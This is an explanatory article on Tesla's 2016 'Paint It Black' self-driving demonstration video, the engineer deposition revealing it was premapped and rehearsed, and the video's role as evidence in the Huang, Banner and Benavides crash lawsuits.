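# Tesla's 2016 "Paint It Black" self-driving video and the Elluswamy deposition

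## What Tesla showed and said in October 2016

In October 2016 Tesla published a video, just under four minutes long, in which a Model X drives through Silicon Valley while the man in the driver's seat does not steer. The video is set to the Rolling Stones' "Paint It Black" and opens with a caption stating that the car is driving itself. Elon Musk, the chief executive, promoted it on Twitter. In July 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, who directed the software for Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, gave a deposition in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. He testified that the video did not show what customers' cars could do at the time, and that the car had followed a route Tesla had mapped beforehand. Reuters reported the testimony in January 2023, in an article that Claims Journal (2023) carried. Lawyers in several crash cases have since tried to show juries the video, and people still disagree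 over whether Tesla misled the public with it or gave a fair preview of something it meant to build.

Much of that disagreement depends on what else Tesla told people in the same two days and what its cars could do that autumn.

### What Autopilot could do in autumn 2016

Tesla switched Autopilot on in customers' cars in October 2015. At launch, the cars could steer, change lanes on highways and parallel park, according to *These are Tesla’s new autopilot features* (Fehrenbacher, 2015). The features were much the same a year later. On the day the video came out, *Watch What Tesla’s Fully Autonomous Future Looks Like* (Korosec, 2016) reported that Autopilot did well on highways, where it also kept a safe distance from other cars. Tesla had not designed it for city streets, and it needed a human to step in.

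Engineers grade such systems on a scale from 0 to 5. Autopilot was at Level 2, where the software does part of the driving and the human watches the road and takes over when the software gets something wrong. A Level 4 car drives without human help, but only under some conditions. A Level 5 car handles every safety-critical task for the whole trip, in any place and any weather.

Level 2 and Level 5 systems are very far apart in engineering terms, but they look almost the same on film because nobody turns the wheel in either case. They differ in whether the driver or the system has to notice a mistake, and footage of a drive without mistakes cannot show which.

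Before first using Autopilot, a driver had to accept a notice from Tesla that described it as "an assist feature" and required hands on the wheel at all times. puls Marktforschung's *Awareness and utilization of the Autopilot* (2016), a survey from that November which Tesla hosts on its website, found that 99% of respondents knew they had agreed to this. The notice covered the Autopilot they already had, not the product that Tesla was about to put on sale.

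When Tesla released the film, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, was investigating whether Autopilot and automatic emergency braking worked as designed in 43,781 Model S and Model X cars. NHTSA's *PE 16-007* (2017) dates the investigation from 28 June 2016 to 19 January 2017.

### The announcement of 19 October

On Wednesday 19 October 2016, Tesla published a blog post titled "All Tesla Cars Being Produced Now Have Full Self-Driving Hardware" and held a press call. In the post, reprinted in full in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016), Tesla stated that every car it built from that day, including the coming Model 3, would have "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability" at a level of safety substantially greater than a human driver's. The hardware consisted of eight cameras covering all sides of the car,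 twelve ultrasonic sensors, a forward-facing radar and a computer more than 40 times as powerful as the previous one. Older Teslas had a single camera (Fehrenbacher, *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech*, 2016), and Musk ruled out fitting them with the new equipment (WGBH, 2016).

The last part of the post describes what the new cars could not yet do, and these caveats matter later in court. Tesla wrote that before activating the new features it would "further calibrate the system using millions of miles of real-world driving". In the meantime the new cars would "temporarily lack" features that older Teslas had, including automatic emergency braking, collision warning, lane holding and active cruise control. Tesla said it would send these to the cars over the air as it validated them, followed by new features, but it gave no dates.

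All of these caveats concern software. Tesla attached none to the claim about hardware.

Rogelberg (2024), in *Tesla scrubs Elon Musk’s original brainchild manifesto from its website*, wrote that the post also warned that self-driving would work only after government approval and "extensive software validation". Those words do not appear in CleanTechnica's reprint of the post or in the copy that Electrek (2016), a news site about electric cars, published the same night. They probably come from the Tesla web page that described the self-driving option to buyers. On the press call, Musk did tell reporters that validating the software and winning regulators' approval would take time, but that "the foundation is laid for the cars to be fully autonomous".

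Musk gave more dates than the post did. According to Electrek's notes from that night, he said the new cars would match the old Autopilot within a few months, surpass it by early 2017 and reach full autonomy by 2018. Fehrenbacher reported that Musk expected a Tesla to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

Buyers did not have to wait for any of this before paying. Tesla withdrew its old $3,000 Autopilot package and replaced it with two options, which Electrek listed:

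| Option | Price | Cameras in use |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced Autopilot | $5,000 | 4 |
| Full Self-Driving | $8,000 in total | 8 |

Self-driving cost $3,000 more than Enhanced Autopilot. Tesla's website, as quoted in *4 Reasons Why Tesla’s Autonomous Driving Announcement Matters* (Korosec, 2016), said the car would be able to drive itself in "almost all circumstances" and that Tesla believed it would be at least twice as safe as the average human driver. Owners would be free to use their self-driving cars to carry friends and family, but could charge for rides only through a future Tesla Network. Korosec added that it was unclear when customers would be able to use any of this. The Christian Science Monitor's *All new Teslas will come with self-driving hardware, Musk says* reported that Musk acknowledged the new cars would at first be less capable than the old ones. A buyer who paid $8,000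 that week therefore got a car that initially did less than a year-old Tesla with the earlier $3,000 package.

### What the film shows

Tesla had planned the announcement for the Monday of that week. *Watch Tesla's New Self-Driving Car System In Action* (Brown, 2016) reported that Musk said on Twitter the company had delayed it because it was rushing to produce a video to prove the technology worked. The video came out a few hours after the announcement.

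The video opens with on-screen text that reads, "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons ..."

A Model X then leaves a garage and picks up its driver, according to *The Tesla Autopilot video was staged, exec admits in court* (McDee, 2023). The route ran from a house in Menlo Park, California, to Tesla's headquarters at the time, in neighboring Palo Alto. The car pulls out of the driveway and drives along local streets, stopping at intersections. It stops for a red light and moves off when the light turns green, which Autopilot in customers' cars could not do. It joins a highway, leaves it and arrives at Tesla's offices, where the driver gets out at the entrance. The car continues with nobody in it, finds a space and parallel parks.

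Most of this appears from a camera behind the driver's seat, with cuts to the car's outward-facing cameras. Business Insider's *Elon Musk shared a video of Tesla's new autonomous driving system* gives the running time as 3 minutes 46 seconds. The Autopian, a car website, described some sections as sped up, whereas Electrek's *Here’s the real story behind Tesla’s ‘staged’ self-driving video* (2023) called the film unedited. The Autopian is almost certainly right about the speed. Electrek put the drive at a few miles, and to cover even three miles in that time the car would have had to average about 48 miles an hour, including red lights, a drop-off and a parking maneuver. "Unedited" can be true only in the narrower sense that Tesla did not cut out a moment when the driver took over.

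Accounts of the driver's hands also differ slightly. CBS News' *Tesla engineer says company faked "full autopilot" video* says they hovered just below the steering wheel throughout. Nguyen, in *Watch two moments from a 2016 Tesla self-driving ad*, describes him as "cupping the bottom of the steering wheel". Both descriptions are consistent with a driver who is not steering but is ready to.

There was a legal reason for him to be in the driver's seat, since regulations at the time did not allow fully self-driving cars, as Fehrenbacher noted that week. But the word "only" in the caption ruled out another reason, that the software might fail. Courts later examined this caption closely. Tesla did not disclose on screen that it had mapped the route in advance or had needed several attempts.

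Musk went further in a tweet, writing that "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all) thru urban streets to highway ...". He used the present tense and referred to "Tesla" rather than to one prepared car. Within the previous day, he had told reporters that Tesla would not consider itself liable if one of its driverless cars crashed, unless the cause was "something endemic to our design". He considered other crashes a matter for the owner's insurance.

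Journalists who watched the film that day interpreted it differently. Korosec took it as an illustration of where Tesla was heading. She pointed out that the drive took place on a sunny day and proved nothing about the millions of odd situations that come up in a city, and she found it very hard to tell how Tesla compared with competitors such as Google. Brown was unimpressed by the setting because Musk had promised a "complex urban environment" and the film showed tidy suburban roads in fine weather. But he also wrote that the new cars would have their fully autonomous capabilities disabled "for legal reasons", suggesting that the technology was finished and only the law prevented its use. Tesla's own explanation, in its blog post the day before, was that the software still needed millions of miles of calibration.

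### The release date and the second film

Tesla released the film on 20 October, California time, though some reports date it to 19 October. Korosec wrote that it came out "early Thursday morning", and that Thursday was 20 October. Business Insider reported that Musk shared it on Wednesday, but the tweet it reproduces is dated 20 October. Twitter also encodes the time of posting in each tweet's ID number, and the number in Brown's link to Musk's tweet corresponds to 12:24 a.m. California time on 20 October. The confusion is understandable because the announcement was on the evening of the 19th and the film came out soon after.

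On Friday 18 November 2016, Tesla released another self-driving demonstration, also set to "Paint It Black", so the song alone does not identify the October film. *Watch a Tesla Drive Itself through Crowded Urban Streets* (Morris, 2016) describes the newer film, in which the car slows when a bicycle swerves in front of it and stops for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Tesla also released a sped-up version set to the Benny Hill theme. Morris concluded from the footage that the car had reached "at least level 4 autonomy", but footage cannot support that kind of judgment. He remembered the October film as mainly a highway drive, though much of it takes place on ordinary streets.

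The film in Elluswamy's testimony, as Reuters reported it, is the October one, "Full Self-Driving Hardware on All Teslas", which Musk promoted with the tweet about the parking spot.

### How long it stayed online

When the testimony became public in January 2023, news outlets disagreed about whether the film was still on Tesla's website. Reuters described it as archived there, and CBS News found the page still available. InsideEVs' *Tesla Staged 2016 Self-Driving Demo Video, Senior Engineer Testifies* (2023) reported that the film was no longer visible on Tesla's site but remained on Vimeo, a video hosting service where Tesla had an account. Perhaps the old page still worked for anyone who had the address, but visitors browsing the site would not have found it. Either way, the public could still watch the film in a place that Tesla controlled more than six years after its release.

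The video stayed online after Tesla deleted every post on its blog from before 2019, in August 2024. Electrek's *Tesla deletes its blog post stating all cars have self-driving hardware* pointed out that the deleted posts included the announcement of 19 October 2016. On 23 August Dan O'Dowd, a persistent critic of Tesla's self-driving software, wrote in a post reproduced by Wccftech that "Paint It Black is still live" under its original title. He may have meant the copy on Vimeo.

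By then Tesla had already gone back on the hardware claim. The computer in the 2016 cars turned out to be too weak for full self-driving, and Tesla began replacing it for free with a newer one, Hardware 3, for customers who had bought the option, according to Electrek (2025). In April 2026 Musk said that cars with Hardware 3 could not drive without supervision either.

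## How the drive was made, and how that became known

The public learned gradually, over more than six years, how Tesla made the film. Tesla itself reported some of this to a regulator less than four months after the release. Former engineers told The New York Times more in 2021, and Elluswamy confirmed most of their account under oath in 2022. Reuters and Bloomberg then published his testimony and Musk's emails in the same week of January 2023.

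### The test miles of October 2016

California requires companies that test autonomous cars on its public roads to report every year how far the cars drove and how often they disengaged. A disengagement occurs when the human driver takes over, either because the system fails or because the driver thinks it is unsafe to let it continue.

For 2016, Tesla reported 550 autonomous miles, all in October and November, and 182 disengagements, according to BloombergNEF. It had reported none for 2015. Electrek's *Tesla had 4 self-driving Model X prototypes last year* gives 168 disengagements for 2016, but Harris's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* also gives 182. The cars were four Model X prototypes with a software build that customers did not have.

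Harris noticed that nearly all the disengagements occurred over one long October weekend and suggested that Tesla might have been filming. Tesla soon confirmed that filming was the main purpose of its public testing in the state that year, so the disengagement figures include the filming. Electrek's *Tesla hints at testing self-driving car prototypes outside of California* quotes a spokesperson who said that the testing "primarily entailed the development of creative assets" for the launch of the new hardware.

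The disengagements work out to one every three miles, roughly the length of the filmed drive. If they had occurred at random, about one run in three would have had none. They probably were not random, because software that fails at a junction once is likely to fail there again. Still, Tesla could not count on a clean run.

The dates also fit Musk's explanation that the film delayed the announcement. Most of the driving took place between Friday 14 October and Monday 17 October, the original announcement day. It rained that weekend. Consumer Watchdog's *In The Self Driving Car Race, Waymo Looks To Be Way Out* reports that 96% of the miles were driven on three rainy days, yet reporters who watched the film remarked on its fine weather. Tesla either filmed during a dry spell or used a run from another day.

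Tesla's report to the state is limited evidence. Some of the miles were driven for the November film, and Tesla did not list them separately. The report covers only public roads, which is probably why Tesla could state that there were "no emergencies, accidents or collisions" although a test car had hit a fence on Tesla's property. Comparisons with other companies are also rough. Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, reported 0.2 disengagements per thousand miles against Tesla's 330 or so, but Waymo left out every takeover that it later judged harmless using simulations.

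### What former engineers told The New York Times

In December 2021 The New York Times published a report on Autopilot, which Deccan Herald also carried. The Times had interviewed 19 people who had worked on the project over the previous decade. All stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation from Musk and Tesla.

Only a few of the 19 gave details about the film. Two former members of the Autopilot team said that software had made a three-dimensional digital map of the route beforehand, which drivers using the commercial version did not have. Three people who had worked on the film said that the car hit a roadside barrier on Tesla property while using Autopilot during filming and needed repairs. According to the newspaper, most of the team had dropped its normal duties to work on the project.

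The map and the collision had not been reported before, and the people who described them had been close to the work. But readers could not tell who these people were or whether they had a grievance, and neither Musk nor Tesla's lawyer answered the newspaper's questions.

In the same report, two people said that Musk's claim about self-driving hardware surprised the engineers and that some of them thought he was promising something impossible. Two former employees said that Sterling Anderson, who led Autopilot at the time, had told the sales and marketing teams not to call the technology "autonomous" or "self-driving" because the words would mislead the public. The newspaper did not quote Anderson on this.

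### Elluswamy's testimony

Elluswamy gave his deposition in a lawsuit brought by the family of Walter Huang, who died in a 2018 crash while using Autopilot. The transcript is dated 30 June 2022, although Reuters and several outlets that followed it said the deposition took place in July.

By the time of his deposition, Elluswamy ran Autopilot's software. In 2016 he was an engineer on the team, helped to make the film and sat in the back seat during filming, according to Zeus News' *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies*. He had therefore witnessed much of what the lawyers asked about. He was still a senior Tesla employee with no obvious reason to make the company look worse than it was, which makes his admissions more credible and his account of Tesla's motives somewhat less so.

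Elluswamy testified that the team set out to engineer and record a "demonstration of the system's capabilities" at Musk's request, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal. Tesla made a 3D map of the whole route from Menlo Park to Palo Alto. The Verge's *Tesla staged Autopilot demo video, says director of software* quotes him as saying the car "was using additional premapped information to drive", whereas the production version relied on cameras and sensors.

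Drivers intervened during the test runs, and the team needed multiple takes to get one without an intervention. When the team tried to show the Model X parking with nobody inside, the car crashed into a fence in Tesla's parking lot. This is almost certainly the collision with a "barrier" that the newspaper's anonymous sources had described.

Elluswamy said the Autopilot in customers' cars at the time had "no traffic-light-handling capability". Mashable's *Remember that 2016 video of a Tesla driving itself?* (2023) quotes a narrower answer, that production Autopilot in November 2016 could not "accelerate in response to a traffic light". Elluswamy answered "It does not" when a lawyer asked whether the film showed how Autopilot performed in a production car at the time.

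Elluswamy said the film was "not trying to portray what was the then state of Autopilot" and was meant to show what Tesla could build.

Elluswamy said he did not recall whether the person in the driver's seat had controlled any of the acceleration or braking, The Verge reported. According to the film's opening caption, that person "is not doing anything".

The Verge also reported that Mahmood Hikmet, head of research and development at the self-driving company Ohmio Automation, criticized passages in which Elluswamy said he did not know about the "operational design domain". This is the engineering term for the conditions in which an autonomous car is supposed to work. It is strange that someone running Autopilot did not know about it, but that has little bearing on what he saw from the back seat in 2016.

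### What a map does at a junction

When a car relies only on its cameras and sensors, its software has to recognize a junction ahead and then find the traffic lights in the camera picture, among the street lamps, brake lights and shop signs. A large junction has several traffic lights, so the software must also work out which one applies to the car's lane, since a green arrow for the left-turn lane doesn't apply to a car going straight on.

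Next the car has to identify the traffic light's color and find the stop line, which may be worn away or hidden under the car in front. When the light changes, it has to cross a stretch of road without lane markings and enter the correct lane on the far side. It may never have driven there before. It has a few seconds, and a mistake at one step can make the later steps fail.

The same car could instead use a 3D map that engineers recorded at that junction beforehand. The map can hold the position of the stop line, the position and height of each light, the lane each light controls and a path across the junction. The software matches camera images against the map to work out exactly where the car is, then uses the map to determine where to slow down and stop. It needs to check only the small part of the image where its own light should be, and tell red from green. Once the light is green,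 the car can follow the recorded path.

A car with a map must still detect things the map can't contain, such as the current color of a traffic light or a cyclist about to cross. Even detecting the color can be difficult. The car parts supplier Delphi reported to California that 28 of its 178 disengagements in 2016 came when its system had trouble detecting traffic lights in "poor sun conditions", according to Consumer Watchdog.

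Hardcoding goes further than mapping. If the car keeps braking too late at a particular junction, an engineer can write an instruction to brake 50 yards earlier there. The next take will look better without the car improving at any other junction.

In the testimony that news outlets quoted, Elluswamy did not specify what Tesla's map contained or how heavily the car depended on it. An ordinary navigation system can choose which streets to take, while a 3D map helps with the harder job of locating lanes, lines and lights once the car gets there. The Verge confused the two when it took the premapping to mean that Autopilot was incapable of "dynamic route planning".

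Premapping is a legitimate method for self-driving cars. Waymo maps the streets where its cars operate, and a car that needs a map can still drive itself wherever the map is good. But Tesla was selling buyers a future car that would drive itself in "almost all circumstances", and success on one mapped route is weak evidence for that.

### The film beside customers' cars

The production software of autumn 2016 could do parts of what the film shows, mostly the highway parts.

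| In the film | In customers' cars |
|---|---|
| Drives along local streets and through intersections | Tesla had not designed Autopilot for city streets |
| Stops at a red light and moves off at green | No handling of traffic lights |
| Uses a 3D map of the route | Cameras and other sensors only |
| Drives on a highway | Steering, lane changes and speed control, with the driver watching |
| Finds a space and parks with nobody inside | Parallel parking at the driver's command |

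The right-hand column describes Teslas with the older hardware because the new cars could do less at first. Tesla had planned to send the new cars the Enhanced Autopilot software in December 2016, but most owners didn't get it until late January, according to Electrek's article on the prototypes.

Traffic lights took Tesla much longer. The owner's manual page *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* describes a feature that tries to stop at every light and may stop even at green ones. Tesla labels the feature a beta and says it "works best on roads that are frequently driven by Tesla vehicles", which suggests that production cars, too, do better at junctions Tesla already has data about.

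### The Reuters report and Musk's emails

The testimony attracted no press attention for more than six months. Reuters, which had seen the transcript, reported it on 17 January 2023 and described it as the first time a Tesla employee had confirmed and detailed how the company produced the film. The New York Times had already reported the map and the collision, but the testimony came from a named witness under oath and added the interventions, the missing traffic-light software and Musk's request. Tesla, Musk and Elluswamy did not respond to Reuters.

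Fortune (2023) wrote that Tesla and Musk had never mentioned the car's mistakes on test runs or the crash into the fence. That appears to be right about the fence but not quite right about the mistakes, because Tesla had reported the disengagements to California and told Electrek what the driving was for. But Tesla did not include any of this with the video, and a viewer would have had to know that the state filing existed.

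Two days after the Reuters report, Bloomberg published an account of internal Tesla emails its reporters had viewed. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023) reports that Musk wrote to the Autopilot team after 2 a.m. in October 2016, about a week before the announcement, to stress how important the demonstration drive was. According to The Verge's summary of the emails, he called it a "top priority" and said he would personally review the team's reports on what they had done to help.

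Elluswamy had testified only that Musk asked for a demonstration. In the emails, Musk also wrote that because this was a demo, "it is fine to hardcode some of it", and that Tesla would "backfill with production code later in an OTA update" (an over-the-air software update). The engineers could write behavior for this one drive and later replace it with software that worked elsewhere.

Musk wrote this at the time, so it is strong evidence of what he knew and allowed. It is weaker evidence of what the engineers then did. Neither the published extracts nor the quoted testimony identifies a specific maneuver that anyone hardcoded.

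Musk also told the team he would present the drive as something Tesla's cars "*will* be able to do", not as something they could do on delivery. According to Bloomberg, he dictated the film's opening text, which is in the present tense: "The car is driving itself."

The Huang family's lawyers had been trying to establish Musk's role through the court. In August 2022 they asked Tesla to admit that Musk had known about a video on its website in 2016, probably this one, and they later complained that Tesla gave no substantive answer. Their complaint is among the exhibits to *Declaration of Lauren O. Miller in Support of Tesla, Inc.'s Motion*, which Tesla filed in May 2023.

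### What "staged" means

The word "staged" came from the first sentence of Reuters' report. Elluswamy does not use it in any of the testimony that the press quoted. Other outlets used stronger language. Zeus News put "faked" in its headline, and Jalopnik wrote in *Tesla Engineer Testifies Self-Driving Video From 2016 Was Staged* that the car "was not driving itself at all".

Reuters had been more careful, writing that the Model X was not driving itself "with technology Tesla had deployed". That wording leaves open whether the car drove itself using technology Tesla had not deployed.

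Tesla took a prototype with special software, sent it along a route the company had mapped, repeated the drive until the software finished without an intervention, and published the result. "Staged" is a fair word for this if it means prepared and rehearsed, with the failures left out. Nobody has produced evidence that a person secretly steered or that Tesla faked the images. The 182 disengagements count against secret steering, because a driver can take over only when the software is driving.

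It is unclear whether the driver used the pedals. The Verge noted that it was also unclear whether the car's software could recognize traffic signals. The software may have read the red light, or the driver may have helped. In customers' cars, touching the brake switches Autopilot off, but pressing the accelerator does not. If the prototype worked the same way, the driver could have pressed the accelerator to start from a green light without ending the run. Elluswamy did not testify that this happened, but he did not rule it out, since he could not recall who controlled the acceleration and braking.

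## The video as evidence in lawsuits over fatal crashes

When a driver on Autopilot stops watching the road and hits something, Tesla's defense is that it told him to keep watching. Lawyers for people who died in Tesla crashes answer that the driver trusted the car because Tesla had encouraged him to. The video, with its caption "The car is driving itself", is useful evidence of that encouragement regardless of who worked the pedals during filming. The lawyers made this argument in three cases. The first settled, the second failed on appeal before any trial, and the third ended in a $243 million verdict that Tesla has appealed.

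### Huang v. Tesla

Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died on 23 March 2018 in Mountain View, California. His Model X was using Autopilot on Highway 101 when it steered out of its lane into the wedge of pavement where an exit ramp splits off. With no car ahead any more, it sped up to about 71 miles an hour and hit the end of a concrete barrier.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate carmakers, published findings in 2020 that helped both sides. It concluded that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations, and that Huang did not react, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. The board criticized Tesla's method of checking drivers' attention by sensing their hands on the wheel. It also blamed California's transportation department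 for failing to replace a damaged crash cushion at the barrier, which made the crash more severe.

The finding about overreliance made the film relevant because Huang's family wanted to show a jury that Tesla had caused that overreliance. Their lawyers therefore questioned Elluswamy about how the company made the film and tried to establish what Musk knew about it. Tesla could point out that the film was 17 months old when Huang died and that its warnings to drivers were more recent.

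The lawyers also wanted to question Musk under oath about his public statements. In one recorded 2016 interview, he said that a Model S or Model X could already drive autonomously more safely than a person. Tesla opposed the questioning. Its lawyers wrote that they could not vouch for the recordings because Musk, like many public figures, was a target of deepfakes, which are fabricated video or audio of real people.

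In April 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker of the Santa Clara County Superior Court rejected this argument and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions for up to three hours. She called Tesla's position "deeply troubling" because it would let famous people say whatever they liked in public and later disown the recordings. Tesla had published the film itself, so it could hardly have made the same argument about it.

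Tesla settled with the family for an undisclosed amount in April 2024, just before the trial was due to start, so no jury weighed the video against the evidence about the game on Huang's phone.

### Banner v. Tesla

Jeremy Banner died in Palm Beach County, Florida, early on the morning of 1 March 2019, when his Model 3 hit a semi-trailer crossing the highway. The truck driver had allegedly run a stop sign. About ten seconds before the collision, Banner had switched on Autopilot's cruise control and then its steering. He was going 69 miles an hour in a 55 zone. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the last eight seconds and never braked. It passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof.

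Banner's family sued Tesla for compensation and then asked to add a claim for punitive damages, which are additional damages meant to punish the defendant. In Florida, a plaintiff must present evidence for such a claim and get a judge's permission before making it, and the family's evidence included the video. Their lawyers argued that Tesla knew Autopilot could not reliably avoid crossing traffic and misled the public about it to make money.

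In November 2023 Judge Reid Scott gave permission. He wrote that nothing in the video indicated that it was aspirational or that the technology was not yet on the market. He also relied on points unrelated to the video: Tesla knew of the risk from cross traffic and had not changed the system, it let drivers use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, and it monitored drivers through the steering wheel instead of with a camera.

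A Florida appeals court reversed the trial judge on 26 February 2025. Kuntz (2025) wrote for a unanimous three-judge panel in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* that punitive damages require the same degree of negligence as a conviction for manslaughter. Gross negligence, as the term is ordinarily used, is not enough. The family had to show that Tesla knew, or reasonably should have known, that its driver assistance features were likely to cause death or great bodily injury.

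The panel found that the evidence did not show this. It described Autopilot as "state-of-the-art" and compliant with all industry and regulatory standards, and noted that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misusing it. Before first using the steering feature, Banner accepted a notice stating that it "does not make your vehicle autonomous".

Kuntz never mentioned the film. He listed "misrepresenting this technology in advertising" among Scott's reasons and returned to it, if at all, in only one sentence near the end, where he wrote that Tesla was not at fault for leaving out technology that nobody had yet built and the company "did not advertise". That is hard to reconcile with the film, in which a Tesla stops at intersections and drives through them without the driver steering. The best defense of the sentence is that Tesla made the film to promote Full Self-Driving, which Banner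 had turned down in favor of Enhanced Autopilot. But the panel did not give this as its reason, so the reversal neither approved nor rejected Scott's description of the film.

### Benavides v. Tesla: the crash

The third crash happened eight weeks after Banner's, on 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). George McGee was driving home in a 2019 Model S with Autopilot on, along an unlit two-lane road that ended at a T-junction. Autopilot's limit there was 45 miles an hour, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it.

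The car's software detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. It gave no audible alert about any of them and did not apply the emergency brakes. The car ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was badly hurt.

McGee's testimony gave little support for blaming the film. He testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that it would not stop for signs or traffic lights. There was no evidence that he had seen the film, though he thought he had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving without their hands. But he said he had believed that the car would stop for a parked car while on Autopilot. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked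 him out 23 times for inattention, and he had often restored it by pulling over and shifting into park and then into drive.

The order describes the film as a commercial and quotes its opening caption. A footnote adds that segments "were staged" and that a Tesla crashed while the company was making the film. Bloom took this from the plaintiffs' statement of facts and listed it among points not materially in dispute, so she did not have to investigate how Tesla had made the film. Another footnote, citing Tesla's statement of facts, says the package McGee bought lacked the hardware that would have let later software make the car self-driving. Tesla had promised in October 2016 to put that hardware in every new car.

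### The ruling of 30 June 2025

Before the trial, Tesla filed a motion in limine, which asks a judge to decide in advance what the jury may see or hear. Tesla wanted to exclude Musk's public statements and its own promotional videos. Judge Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida refused in the *Omnibus Order on Parties’ Motions in Limine*.

The rules favored the plaintiffs. A judge should grant a motion to exclude evidence only if the side seeking to exclude it shows that it is clearly inadmissible on every possible ground. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less likely. A judge can still exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value, but appeals courts have told trial judges to do this sparingly.

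Tesla argued that the "Paint It Black" video was irrelevant because it showed aspirational future capabilities. Bloom answered that Tesla had not shown this was clear from the video itself. She wrote that the accompanying blog post may have referred to the future, but ordinary consumers could have watched the video without reading the post.

She also ruled that it did not matter whether McGee had seen the video. This makes sense given the claims left for trial, which were defective design and failure to warn. The plaintiffs had sued on four grounds, but five days earlier Bloom had dismissed the other two, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. A misrepresentation claim normally requires that someone relied on the false statement, and nobody could show that McGee had relied on the video.

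One of Florida's two tests for a defective design is whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. The ordinary consumer is hypothetical, so a jury can consider what Tesla told the public, including things McGee never saw or heard. The film also mattered to the warnings claim, because a warning to keep watching the road may be adequate for a buyer who thinks of Autopilot as cruise control with steering but inadequate for one who has seen a Tesla film of a car driving itself.

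Bloom's reasoning about the caption is convincing, because a viewer who saw only the film could not have known that it showed a prototype. It is less clear how far the film is evidence of what people expected from a Tesla in 2019. By then there had been two and a half years of news coverage, and a warning appeared on the screen each time drivers switched on the automatic steering. Those facts affect how much weight the film deserves, which is for a jury to decide.

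The ruling was also provisional. Tesla could object again at trial, and Bloom said the company could challenge any statement by Musk that was clearly forward-looking or applied only to fully self-driving cars.

### How the plaintiffs used Tesla's marketing at trial

The trial began in July 2025. The fullest account of how the plaintiffs used the marketing evidence comes from Tesla, which lost the case. In a motion filed after the verdict, Tesla (2025) complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had opened their closing argument with Musk's statements, presented them as part of a company-wide misinformation campaign, and urged the jury to give Tesla a wake-up call.

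Tesla argued that evidence of Musk's statements, other Autopilot crashes, and Tesla's handling of data from McGee's car had tainted the trial. It did not mention the video in that argument, which suggests that the video did less damage than Musk's words. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reported that Bloom had also rebuked the plaintiffs for taking statements out of context, calling this "misleading" and "manipulative".

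Before the trial, Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* had predicted that the punitive damages claim would bring Musk's statements before the jury. The jury did hear them, but according to Tesla, Bloom ruled at the close of evidence that they could not be used to prove Tesla deserved punishment, because McGee had never heard them and so they had not caused the crash. The same reasoning would apply to the film, though Tesla's motion does not mention a separate ruling on it. The marketing could still help to show that the car was defective or the warnings inadequate.

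### The verdict

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33%. The plaintiffs had already settled with McGee. Tesla had to pay only its share of the compensation, but the jury awarded punitive damages against Tesla alone.

| | Jury's figure | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
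| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |

Tesla's total was about $243 million, more than four-fifths of it in punitive damages. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' main expert on liability, told the press that she thought the jury had awarded the punitive damages because of Tesla's "cover up of a lot of the data". She was not on the jury, but her explanation is plausible, and it does not involve the video. Fortune (2025) reported Tesla's position that its failure to hand over the data earlier was an unintentional mistake.

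### Tesla's challenge

On 29 August 2025 Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. It argued that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented it. It also argued that better warnings would have made no difference, because McGee had never read the owner's manual and had ignored the alerts he got that night.

Tesla also argued that the plaintiffs had offered no evidence that Musk's statements led ordinary consumers to expect features the car lacked. McGee was the only consumer who gave evidence, and he knew the car would not stop for a stop sign. This objection is serious, and it also applies to the film. Bloom had ruled that the film could help a jury work out what consumers expected, but the film cannot show how many people believed it. However, Tesla left out McGee's earlier testimony that he expected the car to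 stop for a parked vehicle.

Tesla relied on *Banner* to argue against punitive damages. A federal court that applies Florida law normally has to follow Florida's appeals courts, and Tesla argued that the two cases were practically identical. Bloom had rejected the comparison before trial. She noted that *Banner* concerned permission to add a claim, and that the appeals court there appeared to have had no evidence of what Tesla knew or of other manufacturers' ability to avoid the danger. Tesla replied that the Banner family had presented such evidence, and that evidence too weak to start a punitive claim must also be too weak to win one. The second argument is strong if the evidence was the same in both cases.

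As a fallback, Tesla asked for the punitive damages to be reduced. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, and the two sides disagreed over which compensatory figure to multiply. The full $129 million gives a cap of $387 million, and the punitive award is below that. If only Tesla's share counts, the cap is about $128 million, which would reduce the award by $72 million. Tesla argued that the Constitution required a further cut, to no more than its share of the compensatory damages.

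Bloom denied the motion in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

### The appeal

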